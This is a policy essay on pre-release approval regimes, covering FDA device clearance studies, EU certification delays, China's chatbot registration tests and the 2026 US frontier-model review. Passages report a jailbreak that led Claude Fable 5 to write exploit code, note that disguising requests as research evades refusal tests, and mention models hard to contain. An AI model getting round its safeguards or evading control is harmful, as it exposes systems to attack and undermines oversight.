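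Critics of approval argue that it makes withdrawal harder, partly by creating false confidence. Doctors may assume that a cleared device has been shown to help patients, and so watch it less closely. The title of one article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, illustrates how wrong that assumption can be. It is unclear how many doctors make this mistake, but FDA clearance surely encourages it.

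Approval also gives more people a reason to defend a product. Even before the CPUC voted to expand Cruise's service, it had received 39 responses in favour and three that objected or raised concerns. Many supporters were business groups, but others represented blind and disabled people who stood to gain a great deal from driverless cars. The DMV still suspended Cruise's permits 75 days after the vote, but a company with many more regular customers might have been harder to stop.

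In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the manufacturer run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought to keep the drug on the market, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances for AI devices, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirmatory data. Under such a rule, Makena would have lost its approval by default, and its manufacturer would have had to persuade the FDA to restore it. But some useful products would disappear because their makers could not afford another study, and an understaffed regulator would face a queue of renewals as well as new applications.

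## Delay, abandoned projects and avoidance

Approval burdens good products as well as bad ones. Buyers wait longer, and companies pay for evidence. Companies also drop some projects, or never start them, because the delay and expense would use up the profit. Some activity moves to a place, form or firm that the review does not cover, as when companies keep a takeover below the threshold for merger notification.

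These costs add to one another. In simplified form, a company will start a project only if

q × V / (1 + i)^T > K + E

- q is the chance of approval.
- V is what the product would be worth to the company at launch.
- i is the yearly return that investors demand.
- T is the number of years until launch.
- K is the cost of developing the product.
- E is the cost of the evidence that the regulator requires.

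Suppose a hypothetical project has V = 200, K = 100, E = 30, a 90% chance of approval and investors who want a 15% annual return. If the launch is two years away, the left side is 136 and the company goes ahead. If it is three years away, the left side falls to 118 and the company drops the project. The extra year deprives patients or customers of the product, but the regulator's records show no delay because nobody applied.

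People can easily blame approval for costs that have other causes. Companies also pay for inspections, record-keeping and lawsuits, and they would pay for some testing even if no law required it. The most useful studies therefore compare products that faced different reviews under otherwise similar rules. Several such comparisons exist for medical devices.

### The first product in a category waits longest

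Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in a new category with the next one. The first spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies approval times of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for the next.

Stern found that a device's technical novelty had little to do with how long its review took, and that written guidance from the FDA mattered much more. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would assess it. After the guidance came out, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Much of the pioneer's delay seems to come from working out with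 the regulator what counts as good evidence, and its competitors benefit from the answer. For drugs, earlier research had found that early entrants had the advantage instead. Drugs resemble one another more than devices do, so reviewers need to devise fewer new tests.

Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. A large company can absorb that, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), says only that this is consistent with higher costs for constrained firms. Small firms may also let others go first because a pioneer has to persuade doctors and insurers to accept an unfamiliar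 device.

Approval data do not include devices that nobody developed. Research on genetically modified crops comes closer to measuring such losses. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes work by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda, who concluded that businesses suspend investment when decisions take longer than six years. They did not find this problem where regulators were consistent and prompt. Their main example of discouraged investment was the EU, but European shoppers' hostility to these crops probably discouraged companies too.

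### What happened when the FDA relaxed its review

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies what companies did after the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower risk class. Class III devices generally need full approval, Class II devices usually go through 510(k), and makers of Class I devices mostly only have to register their facilities. In an industry survey of mainly young companies, the average cost of FDA requirements was $75 million for full approval and $24 million for 510(k).

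Rogers compared the reclassified devices with similar ones whose class had not changed, before and after each reclassification. The two groups had followed similar trends in the ten years before reclassification, which makes it less likely that the FDA had picked devices that were already about to take off.

| Outcome | From full approval to 510(k) | From 510(k) to mostly registration only |
|---|---|---|
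| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | 600% more, in device submissions | 72% more, in patent filings |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations 61–71% lower; deaths perhaps 40–70% lower |

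The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, about one new firm entered each of these device types every ten years, and afterwards about seven did. That is still a large effect for buyers of products such as soft contact lenses, which moved out of full approval. Submissions rose by about 850% among firms with little experience of the FDA, compared with 50% among the most experienced, so knowing how to get through the review had evidently protected established companies from competition.

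The price result is less certain. Rogers used an AI model to match devices with the medical procedures that depend on them. When human coders did the matching, the estimated fall in prices was only about 13%.

Submissions jumped immediately after the moves to 510(k), while patents rose gradually. Companies apparently already had products, some of them on sale in Europe, that had not been worth taking through full approval, and then began to invent new ones. The gradual rise in patents is the best evidence here that strict review had kept companies from starting projects.

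### Why less review could make a device safer

Injuries fell after the lightest form of review replaced 510(k), a surprising result that Rogers attributes in large part to lawsuits. In the 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by showing it had complied with federal requirements. When the FDA moved the device to Class I, the maker lost that defence. An injury could then cost it far more, so it had a stronger reason to prevent one.

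Two further results fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which have assets to lose, than at small ones, which can escape a large damages award by going bankrupt. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had lost the legal defence, safety did not detectably change.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) offers another explanation, that innovation itself makes devices safer and that the 510(k) requirement to match an older device discourages manufacturers from using newer and better components. This is plausible for some products, but innovation in general cannot be the whole explanation, because the moves from full approval to 510(k) produced the most innovation and no clear gain in safety. Those moves are a poor test of the narrower claim about matching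 older devices, because the devices had only just become subject to that requirement.

There is a more basic doubt about the injury data. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a critique of an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Fiedler points out that the FDA's adverse event database added reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many devices moved to Class I in the same decade. If the new reporting rules affected those devices differently from the comparison group, they could partly explain the apparent improvement. Rogers answers that the result holds when he divides injuries by the number of procedures, for the 15 device types where he could do so. He also argues that the data showed no change after 2015, which he takes as evidence against a reporting problem. That evidence is ambiguous, because a distortion caused by the 1990s rules would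 not have reappeared in 2015 either.

So the gain in safety is uncertain, and the evidence that lighter review encouraged competition is much stronger. Neither finding supports dropping review for unfamiliar products. The FDA chose devices it considered relatively low-risk for their class, and Fiedler warns that those it moved out of full approval were unlike most others that required it. Rogers also found that safety tended to get worse when the FDA reclassified a device type early in its history and better when it did so late. The estimated turning point was about 30 years after the device's introduction for moves out of full approval, and about 63 years for moves out of 510(k). The exact ages depend on a small number of devices, but the direction makes sense, because once manufacturers and regulators know how a product fails, they can write the lessons into a standard and would learn little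 from another review.

### Europe's queue for certificates

After scandals such as the PIP breast implants, the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation required more clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies, the private organisations that certify devices. Manufacturers needed new certificates for many devices already on sale, and there were too few certifiers to handle the work.

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's association, in which certification took 19 to 22 months on average for medical devices and 17 to 19 months for laboratory tests. Companies volunteered for the survey, so those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the typical times for the three stages of a technical review add up to about 24 months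 for large companies, more than the reported total.

A large company typically waited about six months before the review of its technical file began, nearly 14 months for the review, and another four for the certificate. For about ten of those months, the file was in a queue or in administration, and nobody was examining whether the device was safe. More certifiers or firmer deadlines could shorten those ten months without lowering the standard of evidence, although the FDA's experience with deadlines is a reason to be careful.

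Some manufacturers withdrew products with low profit margins because certification was no longer worth the cost. Unlike a late launch, this took away products that patients had been using. Niche devices are especially at risk, because a test or implant for a rare condition may need as much paperwork as one that sells in large numbers. In surveys, manufacturers also said they had moved some first approvals and launches out of the EU. Azamatov and colleagues find much less evidence on how this affected patients, and the figures don't measure how many of the withdrawn products were any good.

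The regulation also added duties to monitor devices after sale and make them traceable, so approval alone is not responsible for all of this. A manufacturer might have withdrawn a marginal product because of those costs even if certification had been quick. Growth rates are just as hard to interpret. Sales of digital health products and wearables, which mostly face lighter review, are growing by about 15–20% a year, compared with 4–8% for implants. Investors may be avoiding strict review, or the implant market may simply be more mature.

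In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules, having concluded that they had harmed competitiveness and patient care. A separate measure limits how long each stage of certification can take from February 2027. From 2028 certifiers will also have to publish how long they take, which should provide better figures than a voluntary survey.

### How approval can attract buyers and investment

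Strict review can also help the makers of good products. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines how approval affects consumers' confidence in a product they have not yet tried. If buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one, they will pay only what an average product is worth to them, which may be too little to keep the good ones on the market. A regulator that removes many of the bad ones raises that average.

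Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good device is worth 100 to a buyer, a bad one does harm of 50, and half of the devices on offer are bad. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 25, so nobody will make a good device if it costs 40 to produce. If a regulator keeps out four-fifths of the bad devices, the average device is worth 75, and the maker of a good one can earn 35 above its production cost. That margin can pay for the trials, so approval leads to an investment that would not otherwise have happened.

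Heart stents provide some of the best evidence for this. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2015), Grennan and Town studied stents used in American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. At that time, the EU required only evidence of safety, while the FDA also required proof that a stent worked, usually from a large randomised trial. Many stents went on sale in Europe while American trials of them were still under way, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded as the evidence came in.

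European hospitals' use of stents that were in American trials became steadier over time and rose on average. Neither happened for stents that were not in American trials. Companies did take their more promising stents to the United States, and doctors used those more from the start. But the two groups began with similar uncertainty about quality, which makes it more likely that the trials caused the later difference. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which patients had received which stent and how they fared.

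In exchange for this information, American doctors had fewer stents to choose from, 11 on average compared with 39 in Europe, and got new ones ten months later. Grennan and Town weighed these gains and losses in an economic model and found that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible one. Making EU trials at least six months longer would have raised the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers there by 5–8%.

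The study supports required testing more directly than it supports the regulator's veto, since European doctors responded to trials of products they were already free to use. It also measures how much doctors used the stents, so the conclusion that higher sales would encourage investment is an inference. Rogers's results suggest that this inference doesn't always hold. If credibility had been the main effect of strict review on the devices he studied, relaxing the review should have driven firms away, but more of them entered. Doctors need a regulator's assurance less for an established type of contact lens than for a new stent.

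### Switching to open-weight AI models

For AI, the most discussed form of avoidance is a switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Carpenter and Ezell warn that approval breaks down if unreported or foreign activity can continue outside it, and open weights make that easier. If an American review holds back a company's preferred model, the company can download a Chinese one, which could leave the public less safe. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

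The two committees' Republican chairmen published the report on 20 November 2026, and it documents a large shift to Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and it estimated that replacing one of these models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

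But the report attributes this adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the leading models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) likewise credits low prices and efficiency for the models' growing popularity in the United States. The dates also suggest that review was not the original cause. The committees opened their investigation in April 2026 because they already believed dependence was growing, and the executive order creating the American pre-release review came in June. A company that uses a free model slightly behind the best to answer customers' questions also has little reason to care whether the newest model is delayed.

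To show that review caused some of the switching, researchers would need to follow similar customers before and after a regulator delayed a model. If review was a cause, customers waiting for that model should switch more than the others while prices stayed the same. It would also matter whether they came back once the model was available.

The closest thing to such a test came in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide amid government restrictions. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes the suspension as an opening for Chinese rivals and reports concern about whether customers could rely on American AI. A week later, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings. That ranking is weak evidence of displacement, because Fable 5 is not an open-weight model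 and could not have been on the list. Shen's description of an opening for rivals also doesn't show how many customers left. And a sudden suspension probably alarms customers more than a delay before release, since they may already have built products on the model.

Better evidence will be hard to collect. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so sales figures would not include their use of the models. Review could plausibly push some customers to other models, especially for tasks such as cybersecurity where they want the strongest model they can get, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

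### Keeping strong models inside the company

A developer can also avoid a review of public releases by not releasing the model. An AI developer has more reason to do this than a drug company, because an unapproved drug earns nothing, whereas an unreleased model can write code and do research for its owner. Carpenter and Ezell add that a shelved drug poses little danger, but that outsiders can steal an unreleased model and use it.

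Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The report shows that keeping models in-house is a real option, but not that the companies want to do so to escape review. The employees' stated worry was that the models were dangerous, and internal tests had shown some of them to be hard to contain or control. OpenAI did say that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but that is different from deciding to keep a model in-house.

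A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public does part of what a reviewer would want, but if it keeps using the model internally, it removes only the danger to customers. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Company records could provide evidence that review was responsible if managers gave it as their reason. Review would also be a likely cause if developers began to hold finished models longer after June 2026, but only models that the review covered. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison because companies seldom disclose when they finished a model or began using it. A longer gap could also mean that the newest models need more safety work or have become more valuable as research tools. The public evidence therefore shows that developers hold back strong models, but not that they do so because of review.

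### Launching in another country first

Medical devices offer good evidence that companies choose where to launch based on how strict the rules are. When European approval was easier, new stents reached European patients ten months before American patients. After the EU tightened its rules, manufacturers reported moving first launches elsewhere. The size and wealth of the two markets cannot easily explain why the order changed. However, the later reports come from manufacturers, who have an interest in looser rules, and they cover many kinds of device, not just stents.

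The best-known AI delays, such as those of Google's Bard and Meta's AI training, happened in Europe. Neither company needed an approval, so these delays are evidence about regulation in general rather than approval requirements in particular.

As with devices, a convincing case would show developers launching first where no approval was necessary, and changing that order when a country introduced or dropped an approval rule. Researchers would also have to rule out privacy law, language and a shortage of computing capacity as reasons for the gap in launch dates. The American review of 2026 makes such a comparison possible, but a postponed launch, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, is not enough unless the developer releases the model abroad while Americans are still waiting for it.

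## China's compulsory registration of chatbots before public launch

China has the longest-running national regime requiring companies to get official clearance before offering generative AI to the public. The rules took effect on 15 August 2023, and by the end of October 2026 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had cleared 1,245 services. Over the same period Chinese companies became strong competitors in AI, so both supporters and opponents of licensing cite China as evidence.

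### Which services must register

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English text of the rules, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and others may develop and use generative AI without the CAC's permission as long as they do not offer it to the public there. For example, a laboratory can train a model, and a bank can give one to its staff.

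Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice officials apply this requirement to all public-facing AI services, including image generators and interfaces for outside programmers.

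On paper, the registration requirement looks more like notification than approval. Article 17 borrows its filing procedure from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy therefore disagreed about what the CAC was doing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, as a licensing authority would.

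*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, offers a likely explanation. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and found two procedures running side by side. The old algorithm filing is largely a formality. Most public chatbots must also go through a second procedure, in which officials test the model and can block its launch. This is effectively an approval process, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for its offline consultations and tests.

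### From self-assessment to the public list

A typical application goes through five steps:

1. The company files its algorithm online and tests its own model against a national standard. It may hire an outside agency for the tests, but hardly any company had done so by 2024.
2. It submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
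3. It gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can question the model themselves.
4. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The provincial office announces the cleared service, and the national office adds it to a periodic public list.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass the documents to Beijing, and the practice may differ by province. The public list contains little more than names, purposes and filing numbers, so outsiders cannot see how a model scored.

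In July 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described the process to the Financial Times, whose report Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. The employee said that a special CAC team tested the model in the company's conference room. The model failed for a reason that "wasn't very clear", and the company had to ask its peers what officials wanted. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. For makers of medical devices, the FDA's written guidance reduced this kind of uncertainty about what regulators want.

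### What the standard requires

China has written guidance on registration, but officials often ask for more than it contains. The first version was a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025, and CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). AI companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for registration.

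Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern political content and public order, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The main numerical requirements hardly changed between the two versions:

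| What the company prepares | Minimum size | How much it tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | – | 4,000 items, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | – | – |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

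Under the requirement in the last row, a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

Provincial offices often demand higher scores, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000–10,000 general questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, cited sources who said that companies had to prepare 20,000–70,000 test questions and another 5,000–10,000 that the model would decline. Specialised agencies now help companies pass, Woo reports in *China's AI regulations,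 which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*.

### How a model can fail

Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 general questions and refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse. Both results pass, but the chatbot fails because it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. The company loosens its filter, and these wrongful refusals drop to 12. But the chatbot now refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse, below the minimum of 285, so it fails again. To pass, the company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, for instance a question about Communist Party history from an invitation to attack the Party.

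The 90% pass mark for general questions is surprisingly low for a strict censor, since it allows one bad answer in ten. It may be low partly because it applies to the model's raw output, before the service's keyword filters and other controls remove anything.

The pass mark also applies to the average score across all the risks. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5%. This would be a serious flaw in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that helps people build weapons should not pass, even if it is harmless in 30 other respects.

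### How many services have registered

The regulator keeps separate counts for services that have completed the full filing and for applications that use a lighter route.

| Date | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figure for August 2024 comes from Bit Wise, and those for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals for the end of 2024 are the 2025 totals minus that year's additions. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) relays the August 2026 totals, and the latest are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Much larger numbers also circulate, such as the 5,822 registered algorithms that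 Pi and colleagues counted in November 2025, but those come from the older and easier filing.

Firms whose product only calls a model that has already completed the full filing take the lighter route and register with a local office of the CAC. A business that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy needs the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by AppInChina, a company that advises foreign firms. On either route, products already on the market must display the name and number of the registered model they use. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, and 133 services completed the full filing.

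This division of labour seems sensible, because officials would learn little from testing the same model again for every shop assistant or travel planner built on it. It has probably also reduced the workload of the CAC. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up. The CAC cleared about 37 full filings a month in 2025 and 67 a month in the autumn of 2026. It may have become more efficient or less thorough, but the published lists do not show which.

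The totals also reflect subsidies. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives companies a reason to register products they might not otherwise register.

Registration typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The government publishes no refusals, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust its model and reapply. The official refusal rate is therefore zero by design, although the Hangzhou company was turned away once and others may have given up.

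The Chinese news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had been registered. The rest were not necessarily refused registration, since academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

Some products evidently go on sale without clearance, so the register doesn't cover the whole market. By July 2026 a national campaign had taken action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits and Tree. That is more than seven times the number of services and applications that had cleared either route by the end of August, though many of these products may have broken rules other than the registration requirement.

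### What the tests measure

The registration requirements prioritize political content. The keyword list and the questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the 17 political, public-order and discrimination risks. All the lawyers and insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected the officials' own tests to focus on content too.

TC260-003 did include one sentence telling companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of these dangers, and Bit Wise found that the draft of the national standard dropped the sentence. The final list of 31 risks has no entry for weapons, malware or loss of control. An answer that explains how to make a bomb could still count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but a company can meet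 the standard without finding out whether its model could help an expert make a pathogen.

The question banks are also a weak test of determined misuse. As Bit Wise points out, they do not require anyone to try to trick the model, so a chatbot that refuses a direct question can still answer it when a user disguises it as academic research. Other parts of the standard require companies to monitor for malicious inputs, which should catch some of these attempts after launch.

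Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, fit this system badly. A public agent built on generative AI must complete the filing, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on agent safety. But the question banks test what a model writes, while an agent may cause harm by deleting files or sending money. The same paper describes new guidance in which the CAC and two other government bodies direct regulators to use filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the present regime does not cover agents as such.

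*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its compulsory assessments to more severe threats. That is plausible, since the CAC already has access to models before launch and the power to block them, which the British institute that tested GPT-6.2 Astra did not have. The harder part would be testing for those threats. Officials can judge a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden topics, but measuring whether a model can break into a hardened network required specialists and months of preparation. Pi and colleagues already doubt whether the authorities can fully verify the technical documents they receive.

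### Did registration slow Chinese developers?

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argues that registration slows innovation. It points out that 546 AI models were registered in China by March 2024, only 70 of them large language models, while Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had more than 500,000. This comparison is almost no evidence for the claim, because anyone can upload a slightly altered model to Hugging Face, while the Chinese figure covers only models that companies had registered with the government.

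Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public in September 2023, after filing and approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). This was only weeks after the rules took effect. DeepSeek's first algorithm registration appeared in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous.

DeepSeek probably did not have to wait again for each new model. ChinaTalk notes that the registers list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, and mostly don't show new versions. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update, but Bit Wise found little guidance on which updates count. A company therefore waits a few months for its first clearance and can then improve its chatbot largely at its own pace. This keeps the burden of registration low, but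 officials may have tested a much weaker model than the one people are using. The FAA came to certify an aircraft on the basis of outdated software in the same way.

The burden is heavier for newcomers, which cannot earn anything from the mainland public while they wait. Bit Wise expected some of them to turn to business customers or launch abroad first. Foreign companies may wait even longer. Apple received approval for its Apple Intelligence features only in July 2026. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Apple will work with Baidu and Alibaba. Finding acceptable partners may have taken up much of the wait.

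Chinese developers have nonetheless produced models good enough that many American companies have adopted them, so a country can evidently require clearance for public chatbots and still have a strong AI industry. Nobody can say how much faster the industry would have advanced without the rule, because American restrictions on chip exports held it back in the same years. China's experience is also a poor guide to the delays stricter licensing could cause, because its developers can train models and use them internally without clearance. A licence that covered those activities, or required government tests of every major version, could slow developers far more.

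The Chinese rules also regulate services and do not mention the publication of model weights. A developer can apparently release its weights worldwide without clearance, as long as nobody uses them to offer a service to the mainland public. People who download the weights get the model without the keyword filters and monitoring staff that the standard requires of a Chinese service, though some of the political training stays in the model. But even if the developer has registered its own chatbot, the standard did not require anyone to check whether the model could help a user make a weapon.

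## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

The American review of 2026 is almost the opposite of China's registration system. The government checks models for dangerous hacking abilities, but officially developers don't need its permission to release them. Even so, within six weeks of ordering the review, the government had driven one leading model offline three days after its launch and persuaded another model's developer to delay its general release by about two weeks.

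### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for testing the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, determines which models are "covered frontier models". The framework has three steps:

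1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often count them back from public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

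*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate comments by Ferren and Nguyen. Matthew Ferren sees the plan as an attempt to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same model. On that view, the review could succeed without stopping a release. Ferren doubts it will achieve much, because finding a flaw is often easier than getting every school district and water plant to install the fix, and the government has cut its own cybersecurity staff.

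The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the review. Vinh Nguyen wants the government to assess whole systems, because a model that looks unremarkable in an isolated test can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for releasing them. The disclaimer limits only what officials can set up under that section. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

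### The 90-day draft and earlier tests

The White House had nearly signed a similar order in May. That draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when it cancelled, reportedly after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would weaken America's lead over China. Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the May draft contained the same disclaimer about licences.

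The shorter, 30-day window leaves plenty of time to run an existing test, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy network, but far too little to build a new one like it. A review this short therefore depends on testers having guessed in advance which abilities to look for.

The government had also tested models before their release under earlier agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not cover some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

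The order gave the security agencies the leading role and CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that some officials had wanted this arrangement and, days after the order, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Claude Fable 5: a recall three days after launch

The first big dispute concerned two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the call from Amazon, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) gives the number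 of organisations that regained access first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both versions |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could get round the safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls that bar foreign nationals from both versions, even inside the United States; Anthropic cannot check nationality in real time and suspends access for everyone |
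| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

#### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

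Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work.

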